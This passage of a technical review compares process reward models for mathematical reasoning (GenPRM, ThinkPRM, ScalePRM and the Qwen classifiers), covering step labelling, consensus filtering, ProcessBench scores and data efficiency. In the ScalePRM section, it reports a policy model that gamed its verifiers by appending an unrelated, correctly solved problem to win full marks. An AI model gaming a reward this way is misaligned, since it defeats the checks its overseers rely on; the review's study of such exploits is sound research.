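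The last stage is consensus filtering. The team compared the relative progress labels with those from a judge model, apparently QwQ-32B's verdicts, and discarded a solution if the two sets of labels differed on any step. This removed about 51% of the solutions.

Zhang and colleagues had introduced consensus filtering for classifiers. They kept a solution only if the Monte Carlo labels and a judge agreed on where the error was, which left about 40% of their 860,000 samples. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B was built this way too, so consensus filtering doesn't give GenPRM an advantage over the best classifiers. GenPRM may have an advantage in its judge, QwQ-32B, though. Zhang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which scores 61.2 on ProcessBench, 22 points below QwQ-32B.

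Agreement is stronger evidence than either label alone because the two methods tend to fail differently. The completer can recover from a mistake, so the Monte Carlo label can miss it, while a judge reads the step itself. But the filter probably removes many hard solutions, where a weak completer and a judge are more likely to disagree. The remaining 23,000 examples are therefore cleaner than the original pool but may well be easier.

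### How much the labelling rule matters

Zhao and colleagues trained GenPRM-7B with eight versions of the labelling rule and scored each resulting model on ProcessBench, using one critique per step. Besides the ratio, they tried subtracting the success rate before a step from the success rate after it.

| Rule for labelling a step correct | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Older rule: any continuation succeeds | 73.2 |
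| Difference of at least −0.1 | 74.1 |
| Difference of at least −0.3 | 74.1 |
| Difference of at least −0.5 | 74.3 |
| Ratio of at least 0.1 | 73.5 |
| Ratio of at least 0.5 | 73.5 |
| Ratio of at least 0.8 | 75.2 |
| Ratio of at least 1.0 | 72.3 |

The chosen rule scores 2 points higher than the older one. Some of that gain may be luck, because the team compared the rules on the same test set that provides the headline score, and picking the best of several similar models on a test set tends to overstate how good that model is. The median of the eight results is 73.8.

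The drop at a ratio of 1.0 probably comes from sampling noise. If a step leaves the true success rate unchanged at 0.5, and the rate is estimated from 64 continuations before the step and 64 after, the estimate falls by chance almost half the time. A threshold of 1.0 then marks the harmless step as wrong, while a threshold of 0.8 makes this error about 11% of the time. If the judge correctly accepts a step that was marked wrong, the filter discards the entire solution, so a threshold of 1.0 could also leave less training data.

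The result for a difference of −0.5 is more surprising, because GenPRM-7B still scores 74.3 under a rule that should produce many bad labels. The rule labels a step "correct" even if it lowers the success rate from 0.4 to 0, since the drop is smaller than 0.5. If the team applied the same filter to every version, it probably removed most of the solutions with bad labels because the judge disagreed with them. The exact Monte Carlo rule would then matter less than having a good judge check the labels.

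### ProcessBench scores

GenPRM's base models are the R1-Distill models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues adapted ProcessBench's evaluation code, so GenPRM's scores, unlike ThinkPRM's, are comparable with the published scores of other verifiers. They report results for one critique of each step and for eight sampled critiques. With eight, they average the probabilities of "Yes" and accept the step if the average is at least 0.5. For example, if five critiques give a probability of 0.95 and three give 0.05, the average is 0.61 and the step passes.

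| Verifier | Training examples listed | F1, one pass or critique | F1, eight critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenPRM-1.5B | 23,000 | 57.3 | 63.4 |
| GenPRM-7B | 23,000 | 75.2 | 80.5 |
| GenPRM-32B | 23,000 | 77.6 | 82.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 264,000 | 56.5 | – |
| RetrievalPRM-7B | 404,000 | 65.8 | – |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | about 344,000 | 73.5 | – |
| Universal-PRM-7B | unknown | 74.3 | – |
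| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | about 344,000 | 78.3 | – |

With a single critique, GenPRM-7B beats the PRM800K classifier by almost 19 points. It leads the best classifiers of the same size by 1.7 points (Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B) and 0.9 points (Universal-PRM-7B), and neither of these leads is clearly more than chance. An average near 75 on ProcessBench has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so the difference between two independent verifiers has a standard error of about 1.1 points, or somewhat less if both fail on the same solutions.

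The lead also varies with problem difficulty. On GSM8K, the easiest subset, GenPRM-7B with one critique scores below both classifiers, including Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which gets 82.4. Since GenPRM-7B has a higher overall average than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, it must lead by more than 2 points on average across the other three subsets. Zhao and colleagues attribute most of GenPRM's gain to better detection of wrong steps. That would help most on olympiad problems, where Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B misses the first error in more than 40% of faulty solutions.

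The claim that the 7-billion-parameter GenPRM beats a 72-billion-parameter classifier depends on voting over eight critiques. With one critique, GenPRM-7B trails Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B by about 3 points, and even GenPRM-32B is slightly behind. GenPRM-1.5B also needs eight critiques to outscore GPT-4o, which gets 61.9 without being trained as a judge. An ordinary classifier can't benefit from voting because it gives the same score each time, but voting multiplies the compute needed for each verdict.

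GenPRM-7B also started from a different base model, an R1-Distill model built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whereas Zhang and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. Both base models belong to the same family, but only GenPRM's had learned to reason at length from a much stronger model. GenPRM then learned to write critiques from QwQ-32B, which still outscores every version of GenPRM, including GenPRM-32B with eight critiques. When Zhao and colleagues trained a model on the same 23,000 examples without the critiques, it scored 60.0, so the labels alone do not account for GenPRM's result.

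Universal-PRM-7B shows that a classifier can reach this level without Monte Carlo labels. In *AURORA*, Tan, Yao and colleagues (2025) collected solutions from several language models and had a strong model judge every step, given the correct answer. They varied the judge's prompt, took a majority vote over repeated judgments for each prompt, and averaged the results across prompts. Like GenPRM's developers, they spent computation on better labels, but they trained a classifier without critiques.

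### The size of the classifier's training set

The figure of about 344,000 examples for the Qwen classifiers is doubtful. It equals the 40% of 860,000 examples that remained when Zhang and colleagues first tested consensus filtering. For the released classifiers, they describe a larger collection of about 500,000 problems with six to eight solutions each, or 3 to 4 million solutions before filtering. They do not state how many remained, but in a related experiment the filter reduced 3 million samples to 1.5 million.

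Other papers give larger figures for the size of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B's training set. *SCAN* lists about 1.5 million samples, and Han, Buntine and Shareghi (2025), in *Uncertainty-Based Methods for Automated Process Reward Data Construction and Output Aggregation*, list 1.8 million. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B therefore used 15, 65 or 78 times as many training examples as GenPRM, depending on which figure is right. The larger figures would make GenPRM look more data-efficient than its developers claim.

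But the classifier may not have needed all those examples. Nobody has reported how Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scores when trained on a random tenth of its data. If the last million samples added only a point to its score, a classifier trained on far fewer would be almost as good, and the large ratio would mostly reflect how much data the Qwen team had.

### The continuations behind 23,000 examples

Zhao and colleagues do not give the average number of steps in the roughly 47,000 solutions they labelled before filtering. Assuming eight steps per solution and 64 continuations per step, the labels required

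$$47{,}000 \times 8 \times 64 \approx 24 \text{ million}$$

continuations. The total would be 12 million if every problem were easy enough for 32 continuations and 48 million if every problem needed 128. At 300 tokens per continuation, 24 million of them come to about 7 billion tokens.

Under the same assumption of eight steps per solution, GenPRM's labels cost about as much to make as those of much larger datasets:

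| Dataset | Solutions labelled | Continuations per step | Total continuations | Solutions kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenPRM | 47,000 | 64 | 24 million | 23,000 |
| Math-Shepherd | 440,000 | 8 | 28 million | 440,000 |
| Zhang and colleagues, filtering experiment | 860,000 | 8 | 55 million | about 344,000 |

Math-Shepherd has 19 times as many solutions as GenPRM's final set but took only about 1.2 times as many continuations. The true ratio may be even lower, since many of Math-Shepherd's solutions are to grade-school problems and probably have fewer than eight steps. Zhao and colleagues used roughly the same amount of sampling on far fewer solutions and got more reliable labels for each. This may be a good use of computation, but it did not substantially reduce the total.

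Sampling the original solutions and writing the critiques took additional compute. The limit of 2,048 attempts on each of 7,500 problems allows up to about 15 million solutions, though most problems would have needed far fewer attempts. If QwQ-32B critiqued every step before filtering, it wrote about 376,000 critiques, of which some 184,000 were kept. QwQ-32B has more than four times as many parameters as the completer.

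Han and colleagues make Monte Carlo labels with less compute. If a solution's final answer is right, they mark every step as correct without running any continuations. For the other solutions, they first test the steps where the generator's uncertainty rises most, and stop when one fails. They built a set of 40,000 labelled examples from 3,500 MATH problems this way. Skipping the continuations assumes that correct answers have correct reasoning behind them, which is often false on hard problems. Zhao and colleagues run continuations even when the answer is right, so they can catch some of those errors.

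"23K" counts only the labelled solutions that survived filtering, not the roughly 24,000 rejected solutions, the continuations used to produce each label or the text that QwQ-32B supplied. At eight steps each, the surviving solutions have about 184,000 step labels, about 23 times as many as ThinkPRM's set and a quarter as many as DiscPRM's. No person had to mark a step, so a developer with plenty of computing power and problems with known answers could follow the recipe without hiring annotators. Choosing it over Math-Shepherd's recipe would save little computing power, however.

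## What the critique adds and what the base model already supplies

With one critique per step, GenPRM-7B scores 75.2 on ProcessBench, while a model that Zhao and colleagues trained on only the labels from the same examples scores 60.0. This 15-point gap is good evidence that writing a critique before the verdict helps. But GenPRM-7B's base model could already reason at length, so the gap may come more from that ability than from the 23,000 training examples. *ScalePRM* makes the same comparison with a base model that lacks this ability, and there the critiques lowered the score.

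### GenPRM without its critiques

The critiques improved both parts of the ProcessBench score. The table gives the share of faulty solutions in which each model found the first error and the share of correct solutions it accepted.

| Subset | Errors found, labels only | Errors found, one critique | Correct accepted, labels only | Correct accepted, one critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 52.7 | 67.7 | 81.4 | 94.0 |
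| MATH | 55.9 | 74.6 | 80.0 | 87.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 44.8 | 68.3 | 69.6 | 76.6 |
| Omni-MATH | 45.5 | 63.5 | 72.6 | 77.4 |

On average, critiques added 19 points on faulty solutions and 8 on correct ones. A stricter threshold would catch more faulty solutions but also reject more correct ones, so a shift in the threshold cannot explain both gains.

Part of GenPRM-7B's lead over the PRM800K classifier can't come from critiques. The classifier scores 56.5, and the labels-only model already beats it by 3.5 points, with less than a tenth as many listed examples. Cleaner labels or a better base model could account for those points. Adding one critique per step brings another 15.2 points, and voting over eight critiques brings 5.3 more.

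Zhao and colleagues also trained models on only the written critiques or only the Python checks, and tested the full model while making it skip one or the other. All of these scores use eight votes, though voting does not change the score of a model that writes neither a critique nor code.

| Text in the training data | Text the model writes at test time | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 60.0 |
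| Code | Code, not run | 64.2 |
| Code | Code, run | 69.6 |
| Critiques | Critique | 78.8 |
| Critiques and code | Code, run | 66.5 |
| Critiques and code | Critique | 79.3 |
| Critiques and code | Both, code not run | 79.9 |
| Critiques and code | Both, code run | 80.5 |

Most of the gain comes from the analysis in words. Training on critiques alone gives 78.8, and adding code raises this by only 1.7 points. Code improves the result on GSM8K (from 76.4 to 81.0) but lowers it on OlympiadBench (from 80.5 to 78.4).

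The critique-only model scores about 19 points higher than the labels-only model (78.8 versus 60.0), but part of that gap comes from voting over several critiques. If voting helps the critique-only model as much as it helps the full one, the critique-only model would score about 73.5 with one critique per step, which is 13.5 points above the labels-only model.

Zhao and colleagues give no ProcessBench score for the untrained base model writing its own critiques, but they did compare GenPRM-7B with its base model, R1-Distill-7B, in a revision experiment. A generator solved problems from four mathematics benchmarks, a critic commented on the solutions, and the generator revised them. Averaged over two generators, accuracy was 45.7% at the start. After three rounds, it was 47.2% with the base model as critic and 51.5% with GenPRM-7B. When the generators criticised their own work, they reached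 46.1%.

Training therefore seems to have made the critiques more useful, since a generator corrects more of its mistakes with GenPRM-7B's critiques than with the base model's. Part of the difference may come from the prompts, because GenPRM-7B was trained on thousands of examples in its format, while the base model was only given an instruction.

### ScalePRM and a base model that does not reason at length

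*ScalePRM* describes a way to make step labels without human labellers or known answers. The team took 8,000 mathematics problems and had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a general-purpose model, write eight solutions to each. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, then checked every solution 16 times, writing a critique and a verdict for each step. The majority verdict on a step became its label. The team then randomly picked one training example per solution from the checks that agreed with the majority on every step.

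In the pencil problem, suppose 11 of the 16 checks reject the second step and 5 accept it. The majority label is "incorrect", so the five checks that accept 48 pencils are excluded from the training set. The procedure used about a million checks and left roughly 63,000 examples. The researchers also labelled 788 steps from 75 solutions themselves, without looking at the synthetic labels. The majority labels agreed with theirs on 89% of steps, versus 76% for labels from a single check.

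The team trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on this data in three formats. An outcome model gives one yes or no for the whole solution, a second model gives a verdict on each step and writes nothing else, and a third writes a critique before each verdict. An outcome model does not name the wrong step, so the ProcessBench comparison covers only the other two. The team repeated it for six ways of making the labels:

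| Source of the labels | Step verdicts only | Critiques and verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| One check, which the verifier then criticised and revised | 65.8 | 62.1 |
| Majority vote on the whole solution | 66.6 | 65.0 |
| Majority vote on the whole solution, then revision | 66.9 | 63.7 |
| Majority vote on each step | 67.5 | 65.7 |
| One check with the correct answer supplied | 66.4 | 63.2 |

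The model without critiques scores higher in all six comparisons, by 1.6 to 4.1 points. The comparisons are not independent, because all the models share a base and were tested on the same 3,400 solutions, and the smallest leads could be chance. Still, the table is hard to reconcile with a benefit anywhere near the 15 points that critiques gave GenPRM.

The base model is the most likely reason for the difference. R1-Distill-7B had learned from DeepSeek-R1 to work through a problem and to question and recheck its steps, which a model can't do if it must answer "Yes" or "No" immediately. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct had no such training. Its critiques may add little to its direct judgments, and a bad argument in a critique can lead to a wrong verdict. *ScalePRM* lists the lack of reasoning models among its limitations.

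The two experiments also differ in how much of the solution the model is given. *ScalePRM*'s verdict-only model is given the whole solution before it produces its first verdict, so it can use later steps and the final answer as evidence. According to Zhao and colleagues' notation, their labels-only model is given nothing beyond the current step. The verdict-only format may therefore have been a stronger baseline in *ScalePRM*. A single experiment that trained a reasoning and a non-reasoning model in both formats would settle the matter.

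The ranking reversed when *ScalePRM* used its verifiers to train another model by reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote solutions and received a reward of 1 when the verifier's final verdict was "Yes" and the output had the right format. Training with the verdict-only verifier raised its average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks from 34.5% to 44.1%. Training with the verifier that writes critiques raised it to 47.4% and gave higher accuracy on every benchmark. Rewarding answers that matched the known ones gave an average of 43.9%. *ScalePRM* included the outcome model only in a narrower comparison on MATH-500 and two years of AIME, where average accuracy was 33.5% with that model, 34.0% with step verdicts and 41.1% with critiques.

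*ScalePRM* attributes this advantage to the richer feedback in a critique. In this setup, however, the model being trained receives only a 1 or a 0, not the critique's text. The critique can therefore help only if it makes the final verdict more accurate on that model's solutions, or harder to exploit. ProcessBench measures neither, so the two results do not contradict each other.

The second possibility has little support. In runs without the format rules, the model learned to append an unrelated problem that it had solved correctly, and the verifiers approved the whole response. Both step-level verifiers, including the one that writes critiques, gave almost every response full marks within 50 to 100 training steps. The outcome model did not do so until about step 400.

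### The base model before any step label

Khalifa and colleagues prompted four reasoning models to verify solutions, then trained each on the 1,000 critiques and tested it again. This before-and-after comparison is missing for GenPRM. The F1 scores can be compared with one another but not with standard ProcessBench scores. The percentages in brackets are the share of outputs with no usable verdict.

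| Base model | OlympiadBench, untrained | OlympiadBench, trained | Omni-MATH, untrained | Omni-MATH, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 5.0 (51.4%) | 76.3 (1.4%) | 5.4 (55.1%) | 75.7 (2.4%) |
| R1-Distill-7B | 44.8 (18.2%) | 73.4 (1.1%) | 45.7 (20.9%) | 74.0 (1.4%) |
| R1-Distill-14B | 72.8 (13.3%) | 87.3 (2.3%) | 67.8 (18.6%) | 85.7 (2.3%) |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.6 (7.9%) | 73.1 (15.1%) | 55.5 (10.9%) | 73.2 (7.9%) |

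The smallest model's gain of about 70 points is a poor measure of learning. The untrained model scored 5, far below chance, which suggests that it almost never gave a usable "yes" to a correct solution. Approving every OlympiadBench solution would score about 51, so a verifier that had learned nothing about mathematics could achieve some 46 of the 71 points gained on that benchmark. The trained model still scores 25 points higher than such a verifier.

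The 14-billion-parameter model is the more informative case, because it was already a fair judge. Its scores rose by 14.5 and 17.9 points. Part of that gain was available without any training, since a different instruction also raised the scores. Khalifa and colleagues tried three prompts on this model and on QwQ-32B-Preview:

| Condition | R1-Distill-14B, OlympiadBench | R1-Distill-14B, Omni-MATH | QwQ-32B-Preview, OlympiadBench | QwQ-32B-Preview, Omni-MATH |
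|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt: critique the steps, then one yes or no | 72.8 | 67.8 | 50.6 | 55.5 |
| Prompt: give a verdict on each step | 73.3 | 71.4 | 40.1 | 36.6 |
| Prompt: find the first wrong step, then yes or no | 77.7 | 76.6 | 65.4 | 69.0 |
| After training on 1,000 critiques | 87.3 | 85.7 | 73.1 | 73.2 |

On OlympiadBench, prompting the untrained R1-Distill-14B to look for the first wrong step improves its score a third as much as training does, and on Omni-MATH, half as much. For QwQ-32B-Preview, the same prompt gives two thirds of the training gain on OlympiadBench and three quarters on Omni-MATH. Compared with the best of three prompts, training adds 9 to 10 points to R1-Distill-14B and 4 to 8 points to QwQ-32B-Preview. These smaller gains are a fairer estimate of what training adds, although choosing the best prompt on the test set slightly inflates the untrained judge's score.

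The base model's scores also affect how to interpret the comparison with DiscPRM. Khalifa and colleagues report that ThinkPRM beats discriminative PRMs on ProcessBench by up to 8 points. ThinkPRM-14B averages 86.5 over the two subsets, so DiscPRM-14B, which was trained on 712,000 step labels, should average about 78.5 or more. R1-Distill-14B averages 77.2 with the best prompt and no step labels. The estimate for DiscPRM-14B is rough, and ThinkPRM's 15-point lead in the test with repeated checking would put it lower. But if R1-Distill-14B does about as well as DiscPRM-14B without any step labels, the ratio of 8,000 to 712,000 overstates how much each of ThinkPRM's 8,000 labels contributed.

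The labels may have helped reliability more than accuracy. Even with the best prompt, 17% to 18% of R1-Distill-14B's outputs had no usable verdict, and training cut that to 2.3%. A developer who runs a verifier thousands of times during a search would notice the difference even if the prompted and trained models were otherwise equally accurate.

### How much of the gain is repaired format

A model can understand a solution well and still output no verdict. In one of Khalifa and colleagues' examples, R1-Distill-14B checked a 16-step solution to a problem about a continued fraction. It correctly found that the sixth step multiplied out an equation wrongly, and it concluded that everything after that step was flawed. Then it started to solve the problem itself, got √2 by algebra and 1 + √2 from a numerical estimate, and got stuck trying to reconcile the two. If it had been asked for a verdict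 right after checking the sixth step, it would presumably have rejected the solution, which was the correct verdict.

To see how much such failures matter, suppose that the untrained judge had produced unusable outputs as rarely as the trained one, and had been as accurate on the recovered cases as on the rest. With $F$ as its F1 score and $u$ as the share of unusable outputs before and after training, the adjusted score is

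$$F' = F \times \frac{1-u_{\text{after}}}{1-u_{\text{before}}}.$$

For R1-Distill-14B, this gives 72.8 × 0.977 / 0.867, or about 82, on OlympiadBench and 67.8 × 0.977 / 0.814, or about 81, on Omni-MATH. Fixing the format would then account for 9.2 of the 14.5 points gained on OlympiadBench (roughly two thirds) and 13.6 of the 17.9 gained on Omni-MATH (roughly three quarters).

The calculation is only approximate because it treats F1 as the proportion of solutions judged correctly, which it is not. It also assumes that the solutions behind the unusable outputs were no harder than the rest, which is probably false. Khalifa and colleagues found that R1-Distill-14B's accurate critiques usually ran to fewer than 3,000 tokens, while inaccurate ones clustered at 7,000 to 8,000, near the limit. A model probably writes that much because the solution is hard to judge.

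Applying the same formula to the best prompt shows that the formula overstates the effect. The adjusted scores are about 91 on both subsets, well above the trained model's 87.3 and 85.7. If they were accurate, training would have made the model a worse judge apart from its format, which is hard to believe.

A more cautious method treats each unusable output as a guess with a 50% chance of being right. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses this rule for untrained verifiers. Adding half the share of unusable outputs to each score gives R1-Distill-14B 79.5 on OlympiadBench and 77.1 on Omni-MATH before training, and 88.5 and 86.9 after. Format then accounts for about 38% of the gain on OlympiadBench and 46% on Omni-MATH. A plausible range for format's share of this model's gain is two fifths to three quarters.

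The other base models fall outside that range. Format accounts for only 33% to 40% of R1-Distill-7B's gain, even under the generous formula. QwQ-32B-Preview gained 22.5 points on OlympiadBench although its share of unusable outputs nearly doubled, so repaired format can't explain that gain. A better prompt would have produced most of it, however, which suggests that training taught QwQ-32B-Preview how to approach the task.

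Applying ThinkPRM's scoring procedure to the untrained judge would be an easy, direct way to measure what training adds besides format. The procedure ends with a yes/no question, so the judge would give a verdict every time, and the remaining gap between it and ThinkPRM would not be due to format.

### Untrained reasoning models as judges

The highest average ProcessBench score that Zhao and colleagues list is 87.9, from OpenAI's o1-mini prompted as a critic. o1-mini is a small reasoning model from 2024 with no reported training as a verifier. GenPRM-32B scores 82.6 with eight votes. On Omni-MATH, the two models find the first error about equally often (74.8% for o1-mini and 76.3% for GenPRM-32B), but o1-mini accepts 91.7% of the correct solutions, compared with 84.2% for GenPRM-32B.

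o1-mini may still have been trained on step labels or critiques, since OpenAI collected PRM800K and has not published the model's training data. This is less of a concern with QwQ-32B because it comes from another developer, and it scores 83.7 as an untrained judge.

Judges that do not reason at length are much weaker. GPT-4o scores 61.9 and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct scores 19.9. The Qwen model accepts nearly every solution, and on the two olympiad subsets it finds the first error in fewer than 8% of the faulty ones. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a classifier built from that model and trained on step labels, averages 73.5, a gain of more than 50 points. Step labels have much less room to improve a model that starts above 80.

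Zhou and colleagues studied where this ability comes from. They had 15 language models solve problems and judge one another's solutions. The open models had 2 to 72 billion parameters. They measured each model's solving ability by sampling 64 answers per problem. In general, models that solved more problems were also better judges, but the relationship depended on difficulty. On problems of medium difficulty, judging improved steadily with solving ability. On easy problems, solving ability made little difference to judging, and on hard ones it helped only above a threshold.

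The judges also accepted correct solutions more reliably on easier problems and missed more errors in solutions from strong models. A stronger base model is thus a better judge without any step labels, but it will likely have to check solutions from stronger generators too. ProcessBench scores may therefore overstate a recent judge's ability, because the benchmark's solutions come from models from 2024 and earlier.

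For models available in 2026, the closest evidence comes from a different task, labelling the steps of AI agents that use tools. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tests how well untrained judges do this. Gemini-3-Flash-Preview, in its reasoning mode, labelled 81.6% of steps correctly, and the best open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507, labelled 68.5%. Turning on Qwen3-8B's reasoning mode, without changing its parameters, raised its accuracy by 6.1 points on all steps and 5.3 on the first error, which are small gains next to GenPRM's 15 points. On tests with several turns of tool use, however, the chat version of GPT-5.2 clearly beat the reasoning version.

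### Borrowed supervision

These results support an objection to the whole claim of data efficiency. The objection is that the count of step labels omits most of ThinkPRM's supervision, which came from two larger models, DeepSeek-R1 for its reasoning and QwQ-32B-Preview for its critiques.

DiscPRM also benefits from DeepSeek-R1, through the same base models, and still needs far more labels. If Khalifa and colleagues are right about the cause, a classifier must learn from labels what the base model could have worked out in text. Developers can also download the base model for free, but new step labels cost money.

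This reply is sound about the base model. It explains why the critic needs fewer labels, and it fits the *ScalePRM* results, where critiques did not help a base model without long reasoning on ProcessBench. It also limits the claim, because the saving in labels then depends on a base model that already reasons well. Khalifa and colleagues mention in their training details that they fine-tuned Qwen-14B-Instruct, which would be a useful test, but their table of verifier scores includes only reasoning models.

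The reply does not cover the critiques, because ThinkPRM, unlike DiscPRM, was trained on text from a teacher model, QwQ-32B-Preview. With its best prompt, the teacher scores 65.4 and 69.0, far below ThinkPRM-14B's 87.3 and 85.7, so ThinkPRM can't simply have copied the teacher's judgment. With the prompt the team used to collect the critiques, which requires a verdict on every step, the teacher scores 40.1 and 36.6, barely above chance. Those scores are for olympiad problems, and the teacher was probably better on the MATH problems in PRM800K. Even so, it was unreliable enough that its critiques had to be filtered against the human labels.

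GenPRM depends more on its teacher than ThinkPRM does. The teacher, QwQ-32B, is a better verifier than any version of GenPRM, so its critiques may well pass on some of its ability to judge mathematics. The objection is therefore stronger for GenPRM's 23,000 examples than for ThinkPRM's 1,000.

A stronger teacher isn't always necessary. *ScalePRM* repeated its procedure with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct in place of Qwen3-32B, so that one model wrote the solutions, checked them and then learned from the checks, without human step labels. The model scored 52.2 as an untrained judge. It reached 61.8 after training on its own single checks and 65.1 with majority votes on each step, 2.4 points below the best result with the larger verifier.

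Nobody has reported the same experiment with R1-Distill-14B. The model would write critiques of PRM800K solutions, and researchers would train it on 1,000 that agree with its own majority verdicts. If it then scored about as well as ThinkPRM-14B, the 8,000 human labels would have added almost nothing.

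## Label quality against label quantity

The best evidence that step labels helped ThinkPRM comes from a filtering experiment. Khalifa and colleagues generated critiques for all of PRM800K and filtered them in two ways. Process filtering kept the 65,000 critiques in which every step verdict matched the human labels. Outcome filtering, which checks only the last verdict against the correctness of the final answer, kept 128,000. They trained R1-Distill-1.5B on each set and used the two verifiers to guide beam search on MATH-500. The verifier trained on the smaller, process-filtered set did substantially better.

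The gap appears only in a chart, for one model size, so its exact magnitude is uncertain. Still, training on the set with almost twice as many examples gave worse results, and both sets came from the same teacher model.

### How a critique can pass with wrong verdicts

The faulty pencil solution subtracts 18 from 60, gets 48 and ends with 8 bags. A critique might accept the 48 and then reject the last step because 48 ÷ 6 "should be 7". Both judgments are wrong, but outcome filtering keeps the critique because its last verdict is "incorrect" and the final answer is indeed incorrect. Process filtering discards it because it accepted a subtraction that the human label marks as wrong.

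Mistakes can also cancel out. If a solution wrongly gets 48 from the subtraction and then wrongly gets 7 from the division, its final answer is still right. A critique that approves all three steps passes outcome filtering, and a verifier trained on it learns to accept both errors.

The first kind of mistake is probably more common in PRM800K, because only about one in seven of its solutions ends in a correct answer. A critique that stops at the first step it rejects can reject any of the eight steps in a faulty solution and still pass outcome filtering, even though only one of the eight is the right step to reject. The sizes of the two sets suggest that about half of the 128,000 critiques contain at least one wrong step verdict, assuming that nearly every critique that passed process filtering also passed outcome filtering.

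Process filtering checks verdicts but not the reasons for them. A critique could reject the subtraction because "the 18 pencils should have been added" and still pass the filter. Khalifa and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their data may still contain spurious critiques.

The filter is weakest on correct solutions, where a critique that approves every step without checking anything will pass. Of ThinkPRM's 1,000 training critiques, 486 are of correct solutions. The other 514 are of faulty solutions, where a careless critique is much less likely to pass. For example, a critique that rejects one of nine steps at random has a one in nine chance of passing. These 514 critiques are therefore better evidence of real checking.

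Process filtering in this experiment also used the 712,000 human labels in PRM800K, while outcome filtering needed only the known answers. The experiment shows that step labels are useful for choosing critiques, but it doesn't show that the labels have to come from people. A similar comparison in *ScalePRM*, where the labels came from a model's majority votes, found a much smaller benefit from step labels. Its critique-writing verifier scored 65.7 on ProcessBench with votes on each step and 65.0 with votes on the whole solution.

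### The same classifier with different labels

Classifiers depend on label quality too. Zhao and colleagues list three classifiers built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. On ProcessBench, the one trained on Monte Carlo labels averages 28.9, the one trained on human labels 56.5, and the one trained on consensus-filtered labels 73.5.

The three classifiers' training sets differ in problems and solutions as well as labels. Zhang and colleagues, who trained all three, also ran a better-controlled comparison in which they labelled the same 860,000 solutions once with Monte Carlo estimates and once with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as a judge. The table gives F1 scores.

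| Source of the labels | Samples | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, Math-Shepherd data | 445,000 | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
| Monte Carlo, Qwen team's data | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Judge model, same solutions | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| Human labels, PRM800K | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

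The human-labelled set is the smallest and gives the best average score, even though all its problems come from MATH. Monte Carlo labels give the best score on GSM8K, but on OlympiadBench the classifier trained on them finds the first error in only 12.7% of faulty solutions and accepts only 41.3% of correct ones. A likely cause is that the completer often fails on hard problems even when it starts from a correct step, which trains the classifier to reject correct steps.

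The classifier trained on the judge's labels is instead too lenient. On Omni-MATH it accepts 95.4% of correct solutions but finds the first error in only 22.3% of faulty ones. The judge is also too lenient, so the classifier probably learned this from its labels.

Consensus filtering, which combines the Monte Carlo labels with the judge's, removed about 60% of the 860,000 solutions. A classifier trained on the rest scored far better than the one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels and about as well as the one trained on all the judge's labels.

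That puts it near 46.5, not 73.5, further evidence that the released Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B was not trained on just the 344,000 samples that Zhao and colleagues list. The same filter also improved scores when Zhang and colleagues applied it to 3 million samples.

The extra data seems to have helped only after filtering. An early classifier, apparently trained on the team's full collection of 3 to 4 million solutions without the filter, averaged 40.2, about the same as the 40.1 from 860,000 samples. Filtering the smaller set added about 6 points. The released classifier was trained on a large, filtered collection and gained more than 30 points. Some of that gain may come from other changes, such as solutions written by 72-billion-parameter models. But the results are hard to explain by label quality alone or by quantity alone.

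Hard labels (1 if any continuation succeeds) and soft labels (the share that succeed) gave similar results before filtering, but hard labels were clearly better afterwards. The team argues that noise had hidden the difference, and that giving a correct step a soft label below 1 makes correct and incorrect steps harder to distinguish.

### Classifiers that need less data

If classifiers learn little from many of their labels, better data could narrow the gap between them and PRMs that write critiques. Recent work has tried to choose the most informative solutions and to make labels more accurate and cheaper.

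*Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies PRMs for problems that include images. The training data contains 565,096 solutions with 3.17 million labelled steps, and each step's label comes from 16 continuations. Only 3.6% of the steps are labelled wrong, and 7.7% of the solutions contain both correct and wrong steps.

Much of this data is redundant. On VisualProcessBench, a test set with human step labels, the model InternVL2.5-8B scored 52.3 before training and 65.1 after training on all of the data. Training on a random 5% raised the score to 63.3, which is 86% of the full gain.

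To choose solutions more carefully, the team gives each one a score. Let $p$ be the share of its steps labelled correct and $R$ the average success rate of the continuations from those steps. Then

$$\text{BIS} = \bigl(p(1-p) + \alpha\bigr)\,R,$$

with $\alpha = 0.05$ in most experiments. The first factor favours solutions that mix correct and wrong steps. The second penalises steps that count as correct only because a few continuations got lucky.

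Suppose 14 of 16 continuations succeed after step 1 of the pencil solution and none succeed after steps 2 and 3. Then $p$ is 1/3, $R$ is 0.875 and the score is 0.24. If one continuation after step 2 repairs the faulty subtraction, that step gets the label "correct", $R$ drops to 0.47 and the score falls to 0.13. A solution in which every continuation succeeds scores 0.05, because it contains no errors to learn from.

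The team supports this choice with a simplified model of training. Let $q$ be the true probability that a step's label is "correct", $\eta$ the share of labels that noise flips, and $\phi$ the classifier's internal representation of the step. At the best possible parameters, the expected squared size of the training gradient $g$ is

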